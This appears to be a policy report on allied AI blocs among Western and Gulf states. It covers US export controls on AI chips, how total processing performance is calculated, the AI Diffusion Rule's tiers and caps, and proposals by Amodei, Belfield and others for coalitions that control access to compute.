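# Allied AI Blocs Among Western and Gulf States, Export Controls and Access to Compute

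## AI chips, export controls and what members of a bloc would share

An allied AI bloc is a group of states that gives its members better access to AI chips, data centers or models than outsiders get, usually in return for security commitments. The United States is central to nearly every existing or proposed bloc because US companies design most of the chips and US law reaches most of the factories that make them. Other candidates include treaty allies such as Japan, the Netherlands and Canada, as well as Mexico and the Gulf states (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates). Since January 2025, the US government has tried several forms of bloc, including a worldwide system of country tiers that it abandoned within months, agreements with individual Gulf governments, and Pax Silica, a declaration on chip supply chains that the first members signed in December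 2025.

Members of a bloc would mainly share compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. In practice, this means large numbers of advanced chips in data centers. A government can set conditions on access to compute because very few companies can make the chips and US export controls already cover them. Export controls are legal rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places, users or uses without government permission.

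### Why chips are the lever

Governments can control chips more easily than research ideas, though building a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) takes both. Chips are physical goods that are manufactured and sold, so officials can count them and require a license to sell them, whereas ideas leave a country in papers and with the people who know them.

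The supply chain for advanced chips depends on companies in a few countries. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, describes each country's role. The US firms Nvidia and AMD dominate design, using software from Synopsys and Siemens. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced logic chips, which perform calculations, while Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea make the memory. Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and critical machinery. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. At more than 50 points along the chain, a single region holds over 65% of the world market.

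The AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than that of nuclear technology, the usual model for controlling a dangerous good. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from fabrication until it is installed in a data center, and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. The paper discusses an international treaty rather than privileges for allies, but a bloc that wants to track its chips would monitor the same factories.

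Export controls on AI chips give a bloc less leverage than they seem to. Some chip packaging and testing happens in China, which also refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Real Instituto Elcano. China also has its own chip industry, and the controls give it a reason to grow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces most US export controls, acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that its restrictions may give Chinese suppliers an opportunity.

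Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with fewer chips, so a fixed limit on chips becomes less effective over time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that whoever has more compute will still very likely stay ahead and can use the lead to build defenses. That is a reasonable answer for a bloc that wants to keep its lead, but a poor one for a bloc that wants to keep a particular dangerous capability from a rival permanently.

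A bloc gives its members less by sharing AI chips than by sharing the means to make them. Chips have a useful life of only a few years, so a member that leaves soon falls behind without new deliveries, whereas a factory goes on producing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns especially about a country that joins an agreement, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. For much the same reason, *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes allowing chipmaking equipment to go only to places likely to comply with future verification.

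### Measuring a chip

A rule about "advanced" chips needs a number. In 2022 BIS multiplied a chip's operations per second by the bit length of those operations, and exporters complained that nobody had defined an "operation". BIS agreed, and in October 2023 it replaced the measure with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C) the chip can perform per second, in trillions. These steps are the basic arithmetic of neural networks. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS generally matches the speed on a manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip handles several sizes, the highest result counts.

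The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is still a common yardstick. Nvidia lists the standard server version at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. A footnote in an Nvidia datasheet gives half that speed without sparsity, which is the speed US rules count. The chip's TPP is therefore 3,958 ÷ 2 × 8 = 15,832, and using the headline figure would double it. The 16-bit speed is half as high but gives the same TPP because the bit length doubles.

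License applicants calculate the total processing performance (TPP) of a group of chips by adding up the TPP of each chip, according to the regulation as CustomsMobile reproduces it. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the November 2026 US limit on remote access at 12 million TPP, and about 758 H100s would reach that limit.

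### From order to license

If a data-center company in Kuwait orders a thousand H100s, the exporter has to classify the chips and then review the destination, end user and end use before shipping them.

Whether an export needs a license depends first on the item, since most goods need none. The Commerce Control List, kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists advanced AI chips under code 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The main chip category starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, or lower if a chip has high performance for its area, so the H100 is far above the threshold. One company objected that a single listed chip should not make a whole computer subject to control. BIS kept the rule because exporters could otherwise avoid it by building chips into larger machines.

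US rules sort destination countries into groups. Country Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. A listed chip needs a license to go to any of them, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6, two lists of closer partners. All six Gulf states are in D:4, so the Kuwaiti order needs a license. Canada and Mexico are on none of the D lists. Morrison Foerster reports that in November 2026 BIS restored this scheme after the tier system and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, which is the movement of controlled chips from an approved buyer or country to a forbidden one.

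An exporter can need a license because of who the buyer is, even when the destination alone would not require one. A sale to the Canadian subsidiary of a Beijing company, for example, requires a license because since November 2023 the requirement has applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever it operates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that some exporters were unsure whether this still held after BIS stopped enforcing the tier system in 2025. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of May 31, 2026 that the requirement had never lapsed.

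End-use rules apply when the exporter knows that the chips will be used for a forbidden purpose, such as in certain supercomputers or, since November 2026, in data centers that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. After delivery, the buyer may need a new license to send the chips to another country or transfer them to someone else in the same country.

An export that requires a license may still be allowed. Some transactions qualify for a license exception, a standing permission for defined cases. For the rest, BIS and other agencies decide under a published review policy, from which applicants can judge their chances. A "presumption of denial" means the agencies will almost always refuse, while "case-by-case review" means they could decide either way.

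BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower power eligible for case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, when exported from the United States to China. The change took effect in January 2026. The chip must stay under 21,000 TPP and under a separate limit on memory speed, which TPP does not measure. The exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer as a result, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers, and that the buyer screens its own remote users. An independent US laboratory must test the chips. The presumption of denial remains for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of getting an H200 in China than through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

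### Chips made outside the United States

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and the United States claims authority over shipments from there to Kuwait under the foreign direct product rule, even if the chips never enter the US. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* describes several versions of the rule. The advanced computing version requires that the chip be on the control list and that it either be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product or whose essential equipment is. The 2024 text also required a destination in one of the D country groups, or a company with a parent in D:5 or Macau. The destination scope is now worldwide, and the November 2026 rule left it unchanged.

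A chip that meets these tests is "subject to" US rules, but it does not necessarily need a license. To find out, the exporter has to check the item, destination, end user and end use, just as for a chip shipped from the United States. The tests cover only particular kinds of US technology and equipment, so Real Instituto Elcano's description of the rule as catching goods made with even a minimal amount of US technology is too broad. For advanced chips, the result is often similar because leading factories depend on US tools.

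The rule also applies to factories that make chips for Chinese designers. When BIS put 13 Chinese entities involved in advanced chips on its Entity List of restricted foreign parties in October 2023, any foundry making chips for them needed a US license to deliver the chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Washington can therefore restrict what its allies' factories sell even if the allies don't agree, though it can achieve more when they do. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea have accepted much of the US policy, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* attributes the cooperation of chip-producing states to shared concern about China and to alliance politics.

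China has been the main target since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which restricted advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and the help that Americans may give to advanced chip production in China. BIS added TPP, more destinations and the headquarters test in October 2023, then high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and further chipmaking equipment in December 2024. The tier system of January 2025 would have extended controls to most of the world, but BIS never enforced it. Washington then loosened its policy toward China by opening the way for H200 sales. Real Instituto Elcano interpreted this as a "moving gap", in which Washington lets China buy the previous generation, the sales help pay for the next one, and the US lead settles at 6 to 18 months instead of the earlier goal of four to five years. The November 2026 rule tightened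 controls again, on chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

### Owning, renting and using

Export controls work best at the moment of sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls rely on officials being able to check how a buyer uses its chips, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from getting the same compute through the cloud, but don't give officials any of these abilities. How much this matters for a bloc depends on the kind of access its members get.

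A member that owns chips on its own soil has the strongest position. The supplier keeps a legal claim over resale and some leverage, since the owner will want repairs, software updates and the next generation of chips. But the supplier generally cannot switch off chips it has already delivered. Researchers are working on chips that could reveal or limit how they are used, though according to *The Closing Window* this work has not yet gone beyond prototypes and demonstrations. If a US cloud company instead owns the chips in a Gulf data center, the company controls the accounts and the host state controls the building and its power supply.

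Renting chips is different because the customer uses them over a network, in another country's data center, and no chip crosses a border. The operator keeps the hardware, knows who is paying and can close the account the same day. But a customer who has trained a model before then can copy its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and run the model elsewhere. The controls were long looser on renting than on physical shipments. Real Instituto Elcano mentions data centers in Malaysia and Singapore backed by Chinese capital, and BIS (2026) presented the November rule as bringing remote access into line with the limits on shipments.

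A member can also use a model that a developer runs instead of acquiring its own chips. Its companies send requests and get answers back, while the developer keeps the chips and the weights. The developer can log what users do, refuse certain requests or end the service for a whole country at once. It loses most of this control if it hands over or publishes the weights, because users can then run the model on any adequate chips. The tier system would also have required licenses for the weights of some advanced closed models, but the November 2026 rule removed that requirement. Suppliers worried about security will tend to prefer offering use of a model to selling chips, while members who want independence will tend to prefer buying chips.

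### Five questions to ask of any bloc

A declaration with a long list of signatories may not deliver a single chip. Real Instituto Elcano separate the allies in the US system, with whom Washington builds mutual dependence, from clients, who can buy on terms that Washington sets and who come second in a crisis. The label on an arrangement rarely settles which of the two a country has become. The answers to five questions usually do:

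1. Who gets in? An arrangement can name its members or set conditions that any state could meet, and US rules may look past the state to the home of a company's parent.
2. What do members get? It may be chips to own, chips to rent or the use of a model, and a promise of quicker licenses is worth less than a stated amount of compute.
3. What do they owe? Possible duties include guarding data centers, screening customers, adopting export controls like those of the United States and investing there.
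4. How does anyone check? A signed certificate is cheap and easy to fake, while inspections and chip tracking cost more and intrude on the host.
5. Who can withdraw access, and how fast? BIS can refuse the next license and a cloud operator can close an account, but chips that a member already owns will keep running until they wear out.

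## Proposals for a founding group of allies that admits more members

Most proposals for an allied AI bloc start with a small group and a plan for letting others in. The founders would be the states that design AI chips or make them, plus a few close allies. Later members would accept the founders' conditions in return for access. The argument for building a bloc this way has five steps:

1. A few friendly states control the supply of advanced chips.
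2. If they act together, they can stay ahead of China in AI.
3. They can keep the benefits of that lead, such as chips and the use of frontier models, from states that stay outside.
4. Outsiders will therefore accept conditions in order to join.
5. Each new member makes staying outside more costly, so the group grows until it can set rules for everyone.

Anyone can verify that chipmaking is concentrated. The rest of the argument consists of predictions about how governments will behave, and the evidence for those is much weaker. The steps also depend on each other, because a bloc has little to offer without a lead and cannot ask for much in return if it gives its benefits away freely.

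### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), where he offered an "entente strategy" as his current guess. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offer more and more countries a share in AI's benefits (the "carrot") in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s US program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Under this strategy, even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and took the same deal.

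In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he filled in the terms of membership. Members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules for frontier models, help defend each other against AI attacks, and spread the economic benefits, for example by harmonizing how they approve new drugs. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against abuse by its own government. Democracies would join first because they would find it easiest. The coalition would then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards".

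Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join the coalition, but he thinks that even if it stops growing, it will still leave democracies in the best position to contain repressive regimes. That is a much weaker claim, and one could say the same of an ordinary military alliance. Worldwide membership would require a working admission process, but the essay names no body to judge whether candidates meet the standards and no procedure for members that stop meeting them.

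### The Secure Chips Agreement and compute havens

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed an admission process in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written a month before Amodei's first essay. States would qualify by regulating AI. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier models and check whether states met them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that failed the agency's checks. Belfield takes this idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

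To join, a state would have to align its rules with the agency's standards and keep track of its chips. A state that fell short could fix the problem and ask for a new assessment. The agreement would not affect most computing, since Belfield estimates that the chips it covers make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

He would build the agreement in four stages, and the early ones would only tighten existing export controls. Companies would start by giving each advanced chip an identity number and reporting every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin. Next, each holder would become responsible for its chips, and auditors would check at random for missing ones. Later chips would carry security hardware. This might show a chip's rough location by how quickly it responds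 to a signal, prevent it from connecting to too many others, or disable it unless another party keeps renewing its permission. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last stage.

This order lets governments build the checks before they have to agree on whom to exclude. The hardware is uncertain because it is still experimental. Inspections could also take a long time to set up. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members agreed on a model for inspections only in the early 1970s.

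The agreement is also Belfield's answer to "compute havens", which would attract AI developers with lax rules as tax havens attract companies with low taxes. Developers could train dangerous models there, and countries that regulated developers properly would lose business and still bear the risk. Under the agreement, members would refuse to sell advanced chips to a haven, and a stockpile would not help it for long. Belfield expects members to keep refusing out of self-interest, because no government that regulates its own developers wants to equip a competitor that doesn't.

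That works against a country that advertises itself as a haven. A member that passes its assessment and then enforces the rules loosely is harder to deal with, because it already has the chips and its fellow members may be reluctant to accuse an ally. Belfield's audits could catch such a member, but only if the agency can inspect data centers as well as read reports about them.

### An allied partnership run from Washington

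Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together, in what he calls a US-led allied public-private partnership. The candidates are Britain and other European allies, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, all liberal democracies. Companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and OpenAI could also take part. A country might have to join the Secure Chips Agreement first. That would create two tiers, in which any state that regulates AI well could get chips and democratic allies could also develop AI together.

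People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter program is a better model, because frontier AI has military uses and the members would not want to share it with rivals. Allies in the F-35 program fall into three tiers, which reflect how much each country pays, how much technology it receives, which contracts its companies can bid for and how early it gets access.

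Member governments would pool their money, probably by borrowing, and bring in technology companies and large investors. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a leading data center in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-class chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. At the start, members would commit only to buying the next generation of chips, building a pilot cluster and training one model on it. Every year or two, they would decide whether to pay for the next step.

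The data centers would be in the United States, and US security agencies would guard them and vet the staff. Belfield considers spreading them across several countries but expects this would cost more and make security and monitoring harder. In one experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train on a distributed system.

The US government would also make the decisions. Belfield considered consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. He concluded that each could lead to deadlock or let the other members outvote the United States. He therefore expects the US government to notify or consult its partners and then decide. Partners could object or leave the group.

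Threatening to leave would give a member little leverage once the data centers were running, because the chips would stay in the United States and a country that quit would lose its access and perhaps its money. Users in member countries could reach the trained models over a network, or a licensed body in each country could hold a copy of the weights. Members could also buy the partnership's old chips after it moved on to newer ones. These benefits would not give them a say over the next model. Belfield himself cites the awkward precedent of the Manhattan Project, to which Britain and Canada gave research and scientists. The United States excluded them from its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

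The allies would have more leverage before signing. They could threaten to build a rival project with chips from the Netherlands and East Asia, British and Canadian researchers, and energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield doubts they would go through with it, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defense against China.

He compares the partnership with a purely private project and a purely national one. He judges the partnership best on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The ranking leaves out a drawback that he discusses elsewhere. If the partnership got the best chips first, or exclusively, the number of frontier projects in the West could fall from about four to one. A single project is easier to supervise, but its mistakes would affect everyone.

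### Other founding groups

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* is the most concrete of the other proposals and includes draft treaty text. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially any mental task at least as well as people.) The founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence allies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and the countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Forethought's model is Intelsat, a satellite consortium that a small, mostly Western group founded in 1964 and that later admitted more than a hundred countries. However, Intelsat's members were sharing telephone and television links, so a leak would have done far less harm than one from an AGI project.

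The policy writer Anton Leicht is more worried about holding the founders together. In *The Moonshot*, he writes that each potential member brings something different. Europe has industry and money but lacks a frontier lab and the compute to train a frontier model. Canada and Britain have researchers, Japan and South Korea have chip companies, and Norway and Australia could host data centers. A coalition that combined these strengths would also depend on all of them, so a single departure could destabilize it. Advocates of starting small and expanding later tend to overlook this drawback. Founders who cannot be replaced can also bargain over every later admission.

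Other plans choose their founders by geography or leave out the superpowers. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Says US Allies Should Partner on AI to Compete With China* reported that in November 2024 OpenAI proposed a "North American Compact for AI" that could later expand to other partners, including countries in the Middle East. Taylor and Tan's *AI Multilateralism* proposes that a small coalition of middle powers build and jointly own compute, data and models within 36 months, starting with pilots in areas such as green energy trade and biosecurity. This coalition would have to attract members by being useful, because it could not cut anyone off from advanced chips.

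### Would a bloc speed up the race?

The physicist Max Tegmark answered Amodei's first essay within weeks, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly race too, and both sides will cut corners on safety. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race because he expects someone to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and then both sides lose no matter who got there first.

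Anthropic's *2028* (2026) starts from the same fear but draws the opposite lesson. It argues that a close race pushes companies to skip safety tests and makes governments afraid to regulate. If the United States and its allies tighten export controls and stop Chinese developers from copying their models, they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic thinks such a lead would also improve the chances of productive safety talks with China.

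A lead helps only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. The original entente proposal called for scaling quickly, which leaves none of the lead for that. The 2026 version is easier to defend because Amodei also wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models, but his coalition would not oblige its members to slow down once they are ahead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends, since they hold back its Chinese competitors.

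One reader who commented on Tegmark's essay pointed out that much of the dispute is about whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Reaching AGI first will seem very worthwhile to people who most fear a permanent dictatorship, but of little use to those who most fear losing control.

Belfield's reply depends less on being ahead. He argues that a joint project should frighten China less than a purely American one. Washington would struggle to plan a surprise attack with AI if it needed several governments and companies to cooperate, and a training run would be harder to hide in a project with many partners. The partners could also show China edited versions of their risk assessments. These are sensible measures, but Belfield expects China to object anyway, because the partnership would still keep it away from the frontier.

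Some critics of the entente still want a founding group that sets rules for other countries, but they would include China, the main rival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and track chips to verify the limits. Tegmark wants each of the two countries to adopt national safety standards out of self-interest and then press others to do the same. Including China removes the reason to race, but the two governments must agree before either plan can start.

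### How long would the chip advantage last?

Countries without access to chips will try to make their own. China has been trying for years but is still far behind. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its big chip programs before the US controls began, so the controls did not create China's ambition, though they may have strengthened it.

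These numbers compare chip production, but a bloc's lead depends on how many chips it can use. Chinese companies also train on foreign chips that they buy, smuggle or rent. They learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Despite the huge gap in production, Anthropic estimates that the best American models are only "at least several months" ahead. The lead of 12 to 24 months that it hopes for would require much better enforcement than the allies have managed so far.

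In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity but will eventually build its own industry. He still opposes selling it chips, because he thinks the decisive period for powerful AI will probably fall within those years. This is a reasonable case for export controls, but it is hard to reconcile with a coalition that grows slowly by admitting members. A coalition with only a few years of leverage has to persuade most of the world within that time, whereas nuclear institutions took decades to develop.

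### When would an outsider join?

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A rich monarchy that exports energy wants to build a large AI data center. Membership in the bloc would give it chips and services worth 100 points a year. Meeting the conditions, which include audits, screening customers and dropping Chinese suppliers, would cost it 25. Outside the bloc, it could get 30 points' worth from Chinese chips and freely available models. If it joined and the bloc later cut it off, it would be left with aging chips worth 20. Let *p* be the chance that this happens. Joining is then worth

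100 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* − 25 = 75 − 80*p*

and the monarchy joins if the result is more than 30, which means if *p* is below about 56%.

If Chinese chips improve and the outside option rises to 60, the monarchy will join only if the risk of a cutoff is below about 19%. The bloc can win it back by making access more reliable or by relaxing its conditions. If the burden of the conditions drops from 25 to 10, the monarchy will tolerate a risk of up to about 38%. Relaxing the conditions is easier for the bloc, and its chip companies will probably recommend it. But if the conditions include a ban on using AI to watch political opponents, and the rulers therefore put the total burden at 80, they will stay out even with the outside option back at 30 and access guaranteed forever.

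The real *p* is not zero, even for close allies. On June 12, 2026, the day after Amodei published his coalition essay, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

States may also join for reasons that have little to do with compute. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* reports that Gulf governments are betting that Washington will protect them militarily if they become critical partners of companies like Google and OpenAI. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calls AI "the mother of all insurance policies", though Semafor adds that this protection is still untested. A state with this motive might accept stricter conditions than its need for chips would justify, and it would be badly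 disappointed if the protection never came.

The Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration* proposes a US-led technology bloc that would start from the ties between Israel and the United Arab Emirates and might slowly draw in Saudi Arabia. A bloc loses its bargaining power if a candidate can get the benefits without joining. Saudi Arabia has already reached a defense agreement with the United States and gained access to the most advanced US chips, but it has not yet established full diplomatic relations with Israel. Washington therefore has less left to offer in exchange for those relations.

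### Growing without weakening the rules

Each new member brings customers for the bloc's companies, so existing members have a reason to be lenient about admission. It also adds a place from which a rival can obtain chips or query frontier models. A bloc that wanted to look successful could grow quickly by requiring little of new members. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of how strong a bloc's rules are. This applies to Pax Silica, for which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* counts 24 signatories.

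A bloc could limit the damage from a bad admission by admitting members in steps. It could copy the tiers of the F-35 program and let new members rent compute before they owned large numbers of chips. It could also reassess members with each new generation of chips, when they need new deliveries and a refusal would hurt. These measures wouldn't remove the pressure to admit members. To do that, the bloc would have to give the decision to a body that doesn't profit from chip sales, such as Belfield's agency.

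Stricter admission also keeps the bloc small, and a small bloc cannot monitor or govern what happens outside it. Ryan (2026) makes this argument against Amodei in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten members and outsiders alike, so inspectors need access to wherever the risks are, which may be in rival countries. Governments are also less likely to follow rules they did not help write. Ryan points out that the NPT and the IAEA included rivals as well as allies, and wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI.

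Ryan concedes that broad negotiations can fail. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of work. Belfield proposes starting with the allies that already cooperate on export controls and dealing with adversaries later. That would probably get chip tracking started faster. But Ryan is right that this approach leaves out China, the country whose training runs will worry the members most, and a promise that it may join later under rules that others wrote is unlikely to impress Beijing.

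### Democracy as a condition of membership

The Gulf monarchies are hard to fit into a group founded on democracy, but they have money, energy and a strong wish to build. The Middle East Institute estimates that the Gulf states could account for 5–10% of new global AI chip capacity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that speed affects the economics of an AI data center more than any other factor it considered. Doubling electricity prices would cost a US facility less than a one-year delay would. The UAE does well on speed, and would still come fourth in Carnegie's ranking if war delayed its projects by a year and a half. Carnegie also concludes that no single democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

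Amodei's 2024 essay offered benefits to states that supported the coalition's strategy to promote democracy, a condition that fits absolute monarchies poorly. In January 2026 he listed non-democratic countries with large data centers among the actors that worried him, below China and democracies that might abuse AI. A government could seize the data centers on its territory and use the models there for its own ends. Amodei considers this a smaller risk than China, because owning a data center does not give a country the ability to develop frontier models. He grants that building in such countries could help democracies compete, especially if companies from democracies stay in control, and that only very large data centers pose much risk. On balance, he advises caution where the rule of law is weak.

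In his June 2026 essay, he would admit more states by judging them on what they do with AI. A monarchy could join without changing its form of government if it secured its data centers and promised not to use AI for repression. But that promise is much harder to check than the location of a chip, because surveillance happens inside police and intelligence agencies, and few governments of any kind would let foreign inspectors into them. The founders would have to take the monarchy's word on the condition that mattered most to them.

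Belfield's two circles avoid part of the problem. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could buy advanced chips under the Secure Chips Agreement if they regulated frontier AI properly, while only liberal democracies could join the joint project. He expects both countries to resent any limit on their access, and compares their likely complaint to the one many states make about the NPT, which divides the world into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. Still, an outside agency can assess safety regulation and chip tracking, and a monarchy can meet the standard without changing how it governs.

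Some proposals for the Middle East drop democracy as a condition. Yaphe, in *Building an AI Alliance in the Middle East*, thinks a multilateral framework is achievable there if its designers use AI projects to build confidence between governments and get the partners to share the cost. But the Center for the National Interest, which published the brief, expects that the United States will not be able to offer full access to its latest technology. This may be the more realistic offer for a Gulf state, which could join without becoming a democracy, though the founders would keep the best models and the largest clusters for themselves.

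## The AI Diffusion Rule and the American AI Exports Program

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule gave 18 allied countries almost unrestricted access to American AI chips and limited how many chips most other countries could buy. The Trump administration refused to enforce it and promoted exports instead. Its American AI Exports Program helps US companies sell complete AI systems abroad. Officials now decide which American sellers to recommend, instead of deciding how much compute each country could have, as they would have under the rule.

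### Three tiers of countries

Before the rule, exporters could ship advanced AI chips to most of the world without a license. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the earlier controls as "a simple line drawn around China" and a handful of other countries. The rule would have required a license for exports to every country, with exemptions for many buyers. BIS wanted to know where the chips went, because Chinese companies had reportedly bought them through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

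The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company based in one of them could buy the best chips without a license once it certified that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent those companies enough compute to train a frontier model.

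The bottom tier was the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, including China, plus Macau. BIS left the strict rules for them unchanged.

All other countries, about 120 by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, were in the middle tier. It included all six Gulf states, Mexico, India, Israel and Switzerland. It also included 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27, including Poland, Portugal and Greece. The rule changed more for these allies than for the Gulf. Exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to the Gulf states since October 2023, so only the cap was new there, while both the license requirement and the cap were new for Poland.

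### The country cap

If a middle-tier buyer had no special status, the exporter had to apply for a license. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for that country reached a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, and would then refuse further applications. This was one allowance for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Dividing it by the TPP of an H100 gives the number of chips:

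790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A newer chip with twice the TPP would use up the cap twice as fast. Exporters had to attach a firm purchase order to each application, which made it harder to reserve part of a country's allowance for later.

Fifty thousand H100s were still a lot of compute in early 2025. A country that ran them all in one cluster at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. That number was also BIS's threshold for controlling a model's weights. But leading developers were multiplying their training compute every year, while the cap was fixed for three years. BIS intended this gap to open. It wanted middle-tier countries to be able to develop any model short of the frontier.

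The cap did not depend on a country's size, an oddity that ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out. India, with 1.4 billion people, would have had the same allowance as Iceland, with about 400,000.

A government could double its country's cap by giving Washington security assurances, though this did not make the country a partner. Small buyers could each receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and BIS would not count these chips toward the cap. This exemption helped universities and ordinary companies, but smugglers could also have used it by setting up shell companies, ten of which could have ordered 17,000 H100s a year between them. As safeguards, BIS required exporters to sell directly to the final owner and to report any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

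### Approved data center operators

The cap was less restrictive than it looked because a company could legally avoid it by becoming a "validated end user", a data center operator that US agencies had vetted in advance.

A company from any country outside the bottom tier could apply for national status, which covered its data centers in a particular country. It had to agree to security measures and disclose its dealings with government and military organizations in the arms-embargoed countries. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. The limit for each approved company rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027. BIS set these limits to lag about 12 months behind the cluster sizes it expected frontier developers to need.

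| Limit for middle-tier countries | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
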